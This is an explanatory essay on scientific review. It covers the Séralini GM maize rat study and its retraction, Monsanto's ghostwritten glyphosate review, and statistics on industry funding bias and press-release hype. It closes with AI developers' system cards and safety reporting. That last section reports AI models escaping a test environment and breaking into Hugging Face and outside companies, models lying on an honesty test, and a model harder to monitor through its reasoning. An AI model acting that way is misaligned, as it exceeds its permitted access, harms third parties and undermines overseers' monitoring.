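EFSA carried out both reviews without the raw data. In October it asked Séralini's team for more information. EUbusiness' *EU rejects French report linking GM corn to cancer* reported that Séralini refused to hand over anything until EFSA published all the data behind its approval of NK603, and that he told AFP "we will not give them anything". EFSA sent him Monsanto's data but did not make it public, and he complained that it was incomplete. By the end of November, EFSA had received nothing from his team.

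The exception was ANSES, the French food safety agency, which received the raw figures on deaths and tumours, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. ANSES did not accept the study's conclusions either, so the argument that the data would have persuaded reviewers is weak. EFSA eventually published Monsanto's data on NK603, and EU law has since made such publication routine. Séralini and colleagues complained that the files came as PDFs, which made statistical analysis difficult, and that using them required Monsanto's agreement. Séralini was right to ask for that data, but while each side waited for the other, outside scientists could not check either study.

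### The retraction

The journal asked for the raw data in March 2013. On 19 November its editor-in-chief, A. Wallace Hayes, asked the authors to withdraw the paper. They refused, and the journal retracted it at the end of the month. Hayes found no fraud and called the results "not incorrect" but inconclusive, because the groups were small and the rat strain was prone to tumours.

These grounds were unusual. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines the journal follows, advises retraction when misconduct or honest error has made findings unreliable. Séralini's team argued that an inconclusive result is neither misconduct nor honest error. They quote an editorial in *Environmental Health Perspectives* that called the decision "a dangerous erosion of the underpinnings of the peer-review process". Hayes later explained that he was retracting the claim of a definite link between GM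 maize and cancer, which he considered unreliable because of honest error. Séralini's team replied that the word "cancer" did not appear in their paper.

Hayes had a stronger case against the paper's conclusions than for retracting it. The manuscript his journal accepted clearly stated the number and strain of rats, and the raw data revealed no new fault. If the conclusions went too far, the reviewers should have made the authors tone them down before publication. The authors' point about the word "cancer" is also weak, because the press campaign centred on pictures of tumours.

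Two editors' links to Monsanto made the retraction look worse. Richard Goodman, who had complained to the journal about the study's effects on trade, had worked for Monsanto for seven years. In February 2013 the journal made him its editor for biotechnology papers, and he sat on the subcommittee that requested the raw data, until Séralini's team objected to the publisher. Hayes said that Goodman never had access to the data. Hayes, whose consulting work for Monsanto came to light in 2017, told an interviewer that he had no contract with the company when he retracted the paper and that it had no influence on the decision. Neither connection proves that the company controlled the outcome, and neither changes the statistical limits of using ten rats per group, but the journal should have kept both men away from such a bitter dispute.

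*Environmental Sciences Europe* republished the paper with its data on 24 June 2014. The journal's reviewers checked only that the scientific content had not changed, and the editor asked readers in a note not to treat republication as an appraisal of the content. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the study inadequate, citing its small groups, poor descriptions of the tumours and lack of tumour results for individual animals. Sympathy for Monsanto is unlikely to explain that judgment, since the agency had just classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as probably carcinogenic to humans.

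### A larger trial

The European Commission funded a two-year test of NK603 maize through the G-TwYST project (GM Plant Two Year Safety Testing). Steinberg and colleagues used Wistar Han rats, with 50 of each sex in every group and another 20 to be examined after one year. A control group ate ordinary maize, and four other groups ate NK603 from sprayed or unsprayed fields as 11% or 33% of their diet. The team found no harm that it attributed to NK603. Even in this less tumour-prone strain, 44% of the control females developed mammary tumours.

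Among males on the higher dose of sprayed maize, 27 of 50 died early, against 18 of 50 controls (54% and 36%, one-sided p = 0.03), a difference that would have made headlines in another setting. Fewer females died on the same feed than in the control group. The researchers noted that these males had grown heavier, which is known to shorten rats' lives, and that pituitary tumours, the most common cause of death, were no more frequent overall than in the controls. This explanation is plausible, although they proposed it after seeing the result. Chance could also explain the result, since eight comparisons of this kind will produce a p value of 0.03 or lower about one time in five. Females in all four GM groups also had more urea in their blood than the controls after a year, which might suggest a kidney problem, but all four groups were compared with the same controls. To be consistent, a reader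 has to discount both these differences and Séralini's scattered ones, or neither.

The researchers calculated that, even with 50 rats per group, the trial could reliably detect a harm that naturally affects 10% of rats only if it became about 3.2 times as common. With 100 rats per group, the threshold would still be 2.4 times. The researchers also did not test Roundup in drinking water, the treatment that produced the most tumours in 2012, so the trial weakens Séralini's claim about the maize far more than his claim about the weedkiller.

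Unlike the 2012 release, G-TwYST sought outsiders' criticism before publication. The researchers invited more than 700 people from industry, campaign groups, regulators and universities to comment on the plans and again on the draft results. The 70 who took part had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the drafts, but the team published their comments with its replies. It also made the raw data available to anyone interested.

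Two related projects covered shorter periods. *Facilitating a transparent and tailored scientific discussion* (Schiemann, Steinberg and Salles, 2014) describes GRACE, also EU-funded, which fed rats another GM maize, MON810, for 90 days and for a year. France's €2.5 million went to GMO90+, which followed rats for six months. After the European trials, Steinberg and colleagues concluded that feeding whole foods to rats without a specific suspicion of harm adds little to a safety assessment. This is awkward for both sides because it applies to Monsanto's reassuring study as much as to Séralini's alarming one.

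### The review lag

| Date | Event | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2012 | Paper, press conference and first comments from outside scientists | 0 |
| 4 October 2012 | EFSA's first assessment | 15 |
| 19 October 2012 | Joint opinion of six French academies | 30 |
| 28 November 2012 | EFSA's final review | 70 |
| 28 November 2013 | Publisher announces the retraction | 435 |
| 24 June 2014 | Republication with data | 643 |
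| 12 February 2019 | G-TwYST results | 2,337 |

Scientists first commented on the rat study within a day of its publication, and the first institutional review came 15 days after publication. ANSES, the first agency to see raw data, was due to report after about a month.

An ordinary embargo could have removed only the first of these delays. The first news stories would have included the objection that groups of ten rats were too small, but scientists outside the project would still have waited 21 months for Séralini's data and nearly six and a half years to learn whether groups of 50 would show the same results.

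## Company-funded studies and press releases: what the statistics show

The journal that published Séralini's paper retracted it after 14 months. Another paper, which Monsanto employees had apparently helped write without credit, declared Roundup safe and stayed in the literature for more than 25 years.

### The glyphosate review

In April 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a long review of the evidence on Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The review concluded that the weedkiller "does not pose a health risk to humans". None of the listed authors (Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro) worked for Monsanto.

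Monsanto's internal emails became public in 2017 through a lawsuit over Roundup and cancer. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes one from May 2000, in which Lisa Drake, a company official, praised the publication of a safety review "by independent experts" and then credited it to seven Monsanto employees, whose three years of work had included writing. Hugh Grant, later the chief executive, asked colleagues for updates as they built "the PR info to go with it". In 2015 the Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested that the company write another paper for outsiders to "edit & sign", and recalled that it had handled the 2000 review that way.

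Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the acknowledgements disclosed Monsanto's role by thanking its scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments. Retraction Watch reported in *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) that New York Medical College, where Williams worked, found "no evidence" of a breach of its rule against ghostwriting. Heydens was also writing 15 years after the event, but Drake's email dates from the weeks after publication. Few readers, though, would have guessed from the acknowledgements that employees had done any of the writing.

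Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes studied the influence of the ghostwritten glyphosate review and summarised their results in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The review ranks in the top 0.1% of academic work on glyphosate by citations, and the vast majority of papers that cite it do not mention its origins. Health agencies in the United States and New Zealand continued to cite it without caveat after 2017. Some Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors kept it out. Those who defended citing the review argued that the journal had not retracted it.

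Kaurov and Oreskes asked for a retraction on 25 July 2025. The journal investigated for a month and published its notice in late November. Martin van den Berg, the editor responsible, told Retraction Watch that theirs was the first complaint to reach him and that the journal could have acted in 2017, when the emails came out. Nobody at the journal started an investigation for the next eight years. According to AFP's *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study* (2025), critics had written to the publisher, Elsevier, as early as 2002 about conflicts of interest at the journal and raised specific concerns about Monsanto.

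Van den Berg's grounds were that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the review without credit, that the authors may have received undisclosed payment, and that the review's conclusions about cancer rested solely on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although other studies existed.

In 2026 a group of 66 scientists called for the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, date the notice to 29 November 2025 and object that it identified no scientific error. They argue that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors and that the review had disclosed that its authors could not see them. Later reviewers who did see them reached similar conclusions. The European Food Safety Authority said in 2017 that its own assessment would not have changed even if the review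 had been ghostwritten. The group also points out that Kaurov and Oreskes's research was funded by the Rockefeller Family Fund, which it links to litigation against industry.

Some of the group's supporting evidence also has problems. The group relies on a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who also signed the editorial. The publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating that review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland after allegations of ghostwriting, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Kirkland and one of Greim's co-authors stand by their work. The group also cites a 2016 report by four expert panels, but Critical Reviews in Toxicology (2018) published a notice of concerns that the report had not fully acknowledged its contributors. The regulators' own assessments are stronger support, and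 they suggest that the retracted review may have been right about glyphosate, but its readers still had reason to want to know who wrote it.

Regulators read such papers too. A spokesman for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told The New Lede that the agency had cited the 2000 review but had never relied on it for its conclusions. The agency's record on a 2013 paper, apparently Kier and Kirkland's, looks worse. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), which summarises a memo that Mother Jones obtained, reports that the EPA had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the paper and kept using it without telling the public.

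John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, told AFP that there are surely many such papers but that they are very hard to find without litigation. Lawsuits therefore can't show how common the practice is, but researchers can count how often sponsored studies favour the sponsor.

### The funding effect in medicine

Sponsored studies tend to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do, which is called the funding effect. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual way to measure it. Researchers collect the trials of a class of drug or device, group them by declared funding and compare how often each group favours the product. They have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

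The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, from Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues updated the review in 2017, drawing on 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Its main results are risk ratios, which divide the share of industry-sponsored studies that have a given feature by the share of other studies that have it.

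| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

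If 60 of every 100 independent trials found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 industry trials did. The difference is moderate, and most of the favourable industry trials would have been favourable even without industry funding.

The second row matters most for safety claims, but it is also the least certain. It rests on four papers, which the reviewers rated as very low-quality evidence. The interval runs from about a third fewer favourable results in industry studies to nearly three times as many. The best-known evidence for a funding effect is therefore about whether treatments work and shows little about whether companies understate harms.

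The fourth row points to a gap between the results of industry studies and their conclusions, and comparisons of research summaries have found the same gap. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* describes, in its background section, an earlier comparison of industry-supported meta-analyses with Cochrane reviews of the same drugs and diseases. The results were similar, but the industry-supported analyses were more likely to recommend the new drug. Readers can notice this gap if the paper includes the full results, which is one reason to ask for more than a summary.

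*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 highly cited trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). These percentages probably overstate how often sponsored trials succeed, because trials of drugs that work tend to attract more citations. Publishing the full protocol made no clear difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials with a public protocol and 84% of the 50 trials without one, but the comparison is weak because the second group is so small.

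### Studies of GM crops

Two research teams have applied the method to GM crops, the subject of the rat study. Diels, Cunha and colleagues, in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes* (2011), analysed 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of GM foods. Two researchers rated the conclusions while a third, working separately, classified the funding and the authors' employers. Eighty articles were favourable to the product, 12 were unfavourable and 2 were neutral.

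Author affiliation was strongly associated with the outcome. All 41 articles with an author from a company that stood to gain were favourable, compared with 39 of the 51 articles without such an author. Funding alone was not significantly associated with the outcome (p = 0.631). Five of the six articles with a financial conflict were favourable, compared with 29 of the 37 without one.

The funded group had only six articles, too few for the test to find an effect. Even if all six had been favourable, the same calculation would have given a p value of about 0.22. The results therefore don't show that employment biases researchers and money doesn't. Most of the articles with an industry author also declared no funding, although somebody presumably paid for the work. An employee's salary is company money too, so the two categories overlap much more than the labels suggest.

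The count also cannot show which group was wrong, because the same gap would appear whether or not the foods are safe. If GM foods are as safe as ordinary ones, a favourable verdict is usually correct, and the 12 unfavourable articles may include false alarms from small experiments. If some of the foods are harmful, the company authors may have missed the harm.

Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, examined a larger sample of 672 articles on Bt crops, which carry bacterial genes that make them toxic to certain insects. The articles covered how well the crops kill pests (efficacy) and how long this lasts before the pests become resistant (durability), not food safety. The researchers could determine whether 579 of the articles had company ties, and 229 of these (40%) did, either because a company funded the work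 or because an author worked for one. Only 46 of the 672 articles declared a conflict of interest.

| Topic | Favourable, with company ties | Favourable, without |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 81 of 117 (69%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Durability | 42 of 112 (38%) | 69 of 245 (28%) |
| Both | 123 of 229 (54%) | 126 of 350 (36%) |

Favourable outcomes were thus about 49% more frequent in articles with company ties. Part of this difference came from the choice of topic. Efficacy studies tend to have favourable outcomes whoever funds them, and they made up 51% of the articles with company ties but 30% of the others. The counts in the table imply that the difference in topics accounts for about a third of the 18-point gap, and the rest remains among articles on the same topic.

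Guillemaud and colleagues also suggest that authorship or funding statements may sometimes change after the results are known. For instance, a company might add its name to work that turned out well. The result would then explain the company's tie to the study, which is the reverse of the usual assumption.

An earlier study found conflicts of interest in about a quarter of GM crop articles and concluded that they were too infrequent to be a serious problem. Its author worked for ChileBio, an organisation that GM crop developers fund.

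Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for AI safety research. It would need a large set of tests by people without ties to developers, and even METR has done few evaluations without the developer's involvement. It would also need a rule for deciding what counts as favourable, since one system card can contain hundreds of results, including some that embarrass the company. The ratio of about 1.3 from medicine can't be assumed to apply to AI. Drug companies must satisfy regulators who examine their trials, while AI developers mostly work without such a check, so the effect could be larger in AI, though this is a guess.

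### How sponsorship can tilt honest research

A funding effect can occur without anyone falsifying data. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the Cochrane reviewers listed the points at which a sponsor can influence a study, from framing the question to presenting the conclusions.

A company's influence on the research it funds begins with the choice of question. A seed company learns something true and useful by testing whether its maize kills insects this year, but it may be less keen to test whether the insects will be resistant in ten years. If it pays only for the first kind of study, the literature will look reassuring even though every paper in it is accurate.

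Results also depend on the comparator, which is whatever the researchers measure the product against. A new painkiller will look better against a placebo, or a low dose of a rival drug, than against the best existing treatment at full strength. The trial's report can describe the comparison accurately and still mislead a doctor about which drug to prescribe.

Sample size and duration matter especially for safety. As in the rat studies, a short trial such as Monsanto's can miss a slow harm, and small groups can hide a real harm or suggest a false one. Sponsors therefore have little reason to pay for a bigger or longer study, whether they hope to find harm or to find none. A team that measures dozens of outcomes can also emphasise the few that suit it, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

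Finally, some studies go unpublished. Suppose that a test has an even chance of revealing a real harm, and that a company runs it three times. The probability that at least one test finds nothing is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

If a company publishes only the tests that found no problem, outsiders will probably see a reassuring result. This can happen even when each published test is flawless. Public trial registers exist partly to reveal the tests that were not published.

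Contracts can give a sponsor the power to do this. *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Devji and Busse, 2017) reports that companies commonly constrain academic authors' independence through publication agreements, and that industry funds six times as many clinical trials as the US federal government does.

### Evidence against a simple story of bias

Industry trials do well on the standard measures of method. Cochrane found them no worse than other trials at assigning patients to groups at random, keeping track of patients or reporting planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. Companies have the money and experience to run trials properly, and regulators expect them to.

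The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checklists cannot detect. That fits the routes described above, since a checklist for a single trial does not cover the choice of question or unpublished trials. But there is also an innocent explanation. A company has usually tested a drug for years before it pays for a large trial, and drops the ones that look weak, so its trials should succeed more often than those of an academic testing a drug that is unlikely to work. The published comparisons cannot separate the two explanations, and both probably contribute.

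*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on whether these cholesterol-lowering drugs protect against clogged arteries. Studies without industry money found larger benefits, but industry-sponsored studies were more likely to draw conclusions in the drug's favour (18 of 19, against 21 of 28). A company about to spend heavily on human trials has good reason to want accurate results from animals, whereas an academic gains more from a striking result that a journal will print.

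Most of these statistics do not fit Séralini's study, though academic incentives are relevant to it. The statistics compare industry with everybody else, and under Diels and colleagues' definitions a non-profit such as CRIIGEN would count as non-industry. They therefore do not estimate how much a campaign group's money biases results.

*Strategic science translation in emerging science* (Racovita and Spök, 2022) compares CRIIGEN's and Monsanto's statements about the rat study. CRIIGEN praised research that supported Séralini's findings and dismissed the European and French follow-up trials because "their objectives and protocols are different". It also presented the rat study as evidence that the maize was toxic, although Séralini's team had acknowledged the study's limits. Monsanto emphasised those limits and insisted that the study gave no reason to change how regulators assess GM crops.

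Racovita and Spök found far fewer public statements from Monsanto and describe it as taking a back seat. But they worked mainly from websites, press releases and publications. The American lawsuit documents mentioned earlier show that the company urged scientists to write to the journal, which a count of its press releases would not capture. The comparison is good evidence that a campaign group can be as selective as a company, but not of how hard each side tried to influence the debate.

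### Press releases and the news

Most people hear of a study through the news, and reporters often start from a press release. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (*BMJ*, 2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues measured how closely news follows these releases. They compared 462 releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted.

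They looked for three kinds of exaggeration. About 40% of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the article did, 33% turned a correlation into a stronger claim about cause, and 36% of those on animal research drew inferences about humans that went beyond the article. The news usually followed:

| Type of exaggeration | News stories with it, when the release had it | News stories with it, when the release did not |
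|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause | 81% | 18% |
| Inference from animals to humans | 86% | 10% |

These releases came from universities, so hype does not require commercial sponsorship. But the study was observational, and an exciting topic might lead press officers and reporters to exaggerate independently. The study also used the journal article as its standard, so a press release that accurately repeated an article's excessive claims, such as those in Séralini's, would have passed.

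A randomised trial tested cause and effect more directly. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Rachel Adams and colleagues worked with nine British press offices on 312 press releases. They randomly assigned each release to have its headline and main claims matched to the strength of the evidence, to include an explicit statement about whether the study could establish cause, to receive both changes, or to receive neither.

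The effect was small when the researchers compared the groups as randomised. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories in the groups with matched claims and 52% in the others. But press officers could reject the changes, and many unaltered releases were already cautious. When the researchers compared releases by what they contained, the figures were 60% and 32%. This larger difference is less reliable, because the press officers who accepted a cautious headline may have been handling different kinds of study. The most useful finding for a press office is that caution did not seem to reduce coverage. About 55% of releases made the news in either case.

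### Corrections and first impressions

Critics of Séralini's embargo argued that the first story stays with readers even if a better one follows. Psychologists have tested this idea and call it the "continued influence effect". In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. The correction worked better when it gave another cause for the fire.

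Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 such studies with 6,527 participants. On average, corrections removed most of the effect of the false information, leaving a small correlation of about 0.05. Corrections worked less well if the original claim came from a credible source, if people had met it several times, or if time passed before the correction arrived. All three conditions can apply to a peer-reviewed study on the front page, and the third is some reason to care about the review lag.

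Still, the experiments support the critics only in part, because people who read a correction mostly accept it. The larger problem may be that many people never see one, which laboratory studies can't measure because every participant is shown the correction. Outside the laboratory, for example, scientists and health agencies went on citing the glyphosate review for years after the emails had come out.

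None of this research isolates the effect of forbidding reporters to seek outside comment. Sumner's team compared press releases and Adams's team altered them, but neither varied whom a reporter could call. The nearest evidence comes from *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (2019), in which Francien Bossema and colleagues reanalysed the British stories and added a Dutch sample. Only about 7% of the stories quoted an outside expert whom the press release had not supplied. The odds of an exaggerated claim about cause were 2.6 times as high in stories without such a quotation. Reporters who call an outsider are probably more careful in other ways too, so the call may explain only part of the difference. Most of these reporters were presumably free to make that call, so lifting a ban would not by itself ensure that many of them did.

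## What AI developers publish about safety, and when it appears

An AI developer writes both the announcement of a new model and the report on its safety, and can publish them without an outside editor's approval. A university press office, by contrast, promotes papers that a journal has already accepted.

### Inside a system card

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June 2026, is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic produced the card but drew on outsiders for parts of it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's hacking abilities and tried to break its safeguards, and Andon Labs contributed to the alignment assessment. One section contains Claude's own review of that assessment.

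OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, covers three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI sets its own risk levels in its Preparedness Framework. It treats all three models as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for AI self-improvement. Much of the card consists of test results in areas such as harmful requests, medical advice, attempts to trick the model and accidental loss of a user's data.

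In one test, OpenAI tries to predict how often Sol will break OpenAI's policies in ordinary use. The company takes real user conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, removes the last reply, has Sol write a new one and checks it with an automated grader. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from Sol would break the company's harassment policy. Only two kinds of violation changed significantly from GPT-5.5. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

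Real conversations are better test material than invented ones, but they are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. OpenAI also used a lenient significance level of 0.1 and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. If it compared ten categories, one apparent change would be expected by chance. It couldn't fairly check the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card against what later happened because it had changed its method too much in between.

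Google publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarizes them in its model cards, according to Google DeepMind's safety page. Many other developers publish much less. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, but safety-critical categories often in fewer than half.

### Choices that stay with the developer

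Thresholds are the clearest example. For the Fable 5.1 card in September, Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to be informative and used simulated people as targets. These objections are reasonable, and readers know about them only because Anthropic reported the score. But the company set the threshold, chose the test and then judged the result inconclusive itself.

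Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's tracking of company safety policies, argues that other developers have made more questionable decisions. In August 2025 xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, which in Gallagher's reading should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had intended those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability.

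Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing a threshold could have forced a slowdown. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. This is an insider's opinion, but any company that must stop selling when its own test comes out badly would face the same pressure.

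Published safety results can depend on which version of a model the developer tests. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In tests of how well models write software attacks, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its safeguards detect such work and pass it to that older model. A reader could conclude that the new model was a large advance in hacking or hardly an advance at all, depending on which version's results they saw. Anthropic decides case by case which version to test and notes the choice in the system card.

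Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that most developers reported test results for their models either with safeguards or without them, but not both. Results without safeguards show what could happen if someone got around them, while results with safeguards show what an ordinary user will meet. The researchers then tested four models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, so they seemed about equally knowledgeable. When the researchers turned the questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge scores alone would not have shown that GPT-4o was the greater worry. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so the chemistry questions were only a stand-in for dangerous ability.

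OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for forbidden content without the outer safeguards, which made the tests more demanding. On 6 August, the company put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT under the same name but kept the old one in its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI's addendum on the change, *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls them the July and August versions. Anyone citing a test of "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore has to check its date to know which version was tested.

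Developers also decide how long people have to think about the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks each company to state how much time its safety team had with the results before launch. In some past releases, the team had a few hours or days. Outside testers also have limited time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that short access is enough to find obvious weaknesses, while longer access gives more assurance but may delay a release.

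Haste may also explain some plain mistakes. In the executive summary of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic first gave the model's alignment risk as "low", although its detailed assessment was "very low". It corrected the summary on 25 June, 16 days after launch. In September it raised the rating for the next model to "low", so anyone who had read only the original June summary would have seen no change. The June error was probably not self-serving, since it made the model sound riskier than Anthropic believed, but it was in the part of the document that a reporter on deadline is most likely to read.

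Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, complain more broadly about what developers' reports leave out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows of these incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is more convincing for Anthropic, whose models' break-ins nobody had detected at the time, than for OpenAI, since Freedman and Hadfield also report that Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. Freedman runs Fathom, and the article promotes a bill that would license independent verifiers.

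### Seven releases and their review lags

Developers do most of their reporting at launch. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) counted 1,493 tests that developers had run on their own models, covering matters such as fairness and environmental impact. Developers reported 87% of these tests at release. Some of the other results came too late to help anyone choose a model. For instance, the fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model.

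The table below gives dates for seven 2026 releases from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each with an announcement that can be dated at least to the week. This is a convenience sample of closely watched models from companies that document their work relatively well, so it probably makes the industry look better than it is. As before, the review lag counts only reviews by outsiders with access to the model or to unpublished evidence, while a critical assessment can be an informed reading of the public documents. Where an entry is "None found", one may still exist.

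| Release | Announced | Safety report | First outside evaluation | First critical assessment | Review lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February | None of its own | None found | Undated | Open |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | With the release | None found | None found | Open |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 June | 9 June, inside the card | By 13 June | 0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 26 June | 26 June | Before 9 July | 0 days |
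| GPT-5.6 (August versions) | 6 August | 6 August | None found | None found | Open |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 September | 1 September, inside the card | About 4 September | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Week of 4 September | At launch | None found | By 4 September | Open |

The lags of zero for the two Claude models are generous, because METR and others tested the models before launch but the public got the results in Anthropic's document. METR's list of evaluations, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, has no entry for either model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published a separate report on the day of the announcement, after OpenAI's legal and communications staff had approved the text. If only reports that evaluators publish themselves count, GPT-5.6 Sol is the only one of the seven releases with a known lag. METR's list includes no Google models, although METR examined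 Google in its broader risk report early in the year.

Reviews of the public documents appeared within days. Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5 card was online within four days of launch, and a listing of *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* dates the next review to about three days after release. In *GPT-5.6*, written before the model's general release, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card a light read that omitted much of what Anthropic's cards cover. A reviewer working from public documents can spot gaps and contradictions but can't discover a danger that the developer failed to test for.

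Even when a developer publishes its safety report without delay, there can be a period when few outsiders can check it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners. General release followed 13 days later. Until then, independent scientists could read OpenAI's card and METR's report, but only partners could try the model. In its announcement, OpenAI promised a larger set of evaluation results for the broad release and complained that this kind of government process keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

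OpenAI began publicizing GPT-6 Astra before the safety report was available. In a post before the launch, it said that, based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face break-in, its production safeguards would probably have prevented the incident. It left further details of its safety testing for the system card. That claim was therefore public before the launch date given in the table.

In the Astra documents, OpenAI also reported about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, but it acknowledged in the system card that Astra is harder to monitor. A monitor that depends on a model's written reasoning may raise fewer flags because the reasoning has become less informative. Gonzales (2026) opened a launch-week article, *GPT-6 Astra*, with the monitoring problem, which suggests that an unwelcome finding in a system card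 can reach the news quickly.

### Late and missing reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. In 2023 it had promised the White House to publish one for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. On 2 April a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The report had still not appeared a week later, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

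Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the model's launch. In it, the company postponed the detailed technical report until the models were generally available. Fortune reported that critics found the card meagre. OpenAI had also been late that year, publishing the card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after releasing the tool. It decided not to publish a report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, this was "not a frontier model".

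The February 2026 case of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning, is harder to judge. On 12 February Google released an update that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Pressed further, Google said it had run extra safety tests and that they supported the launch.

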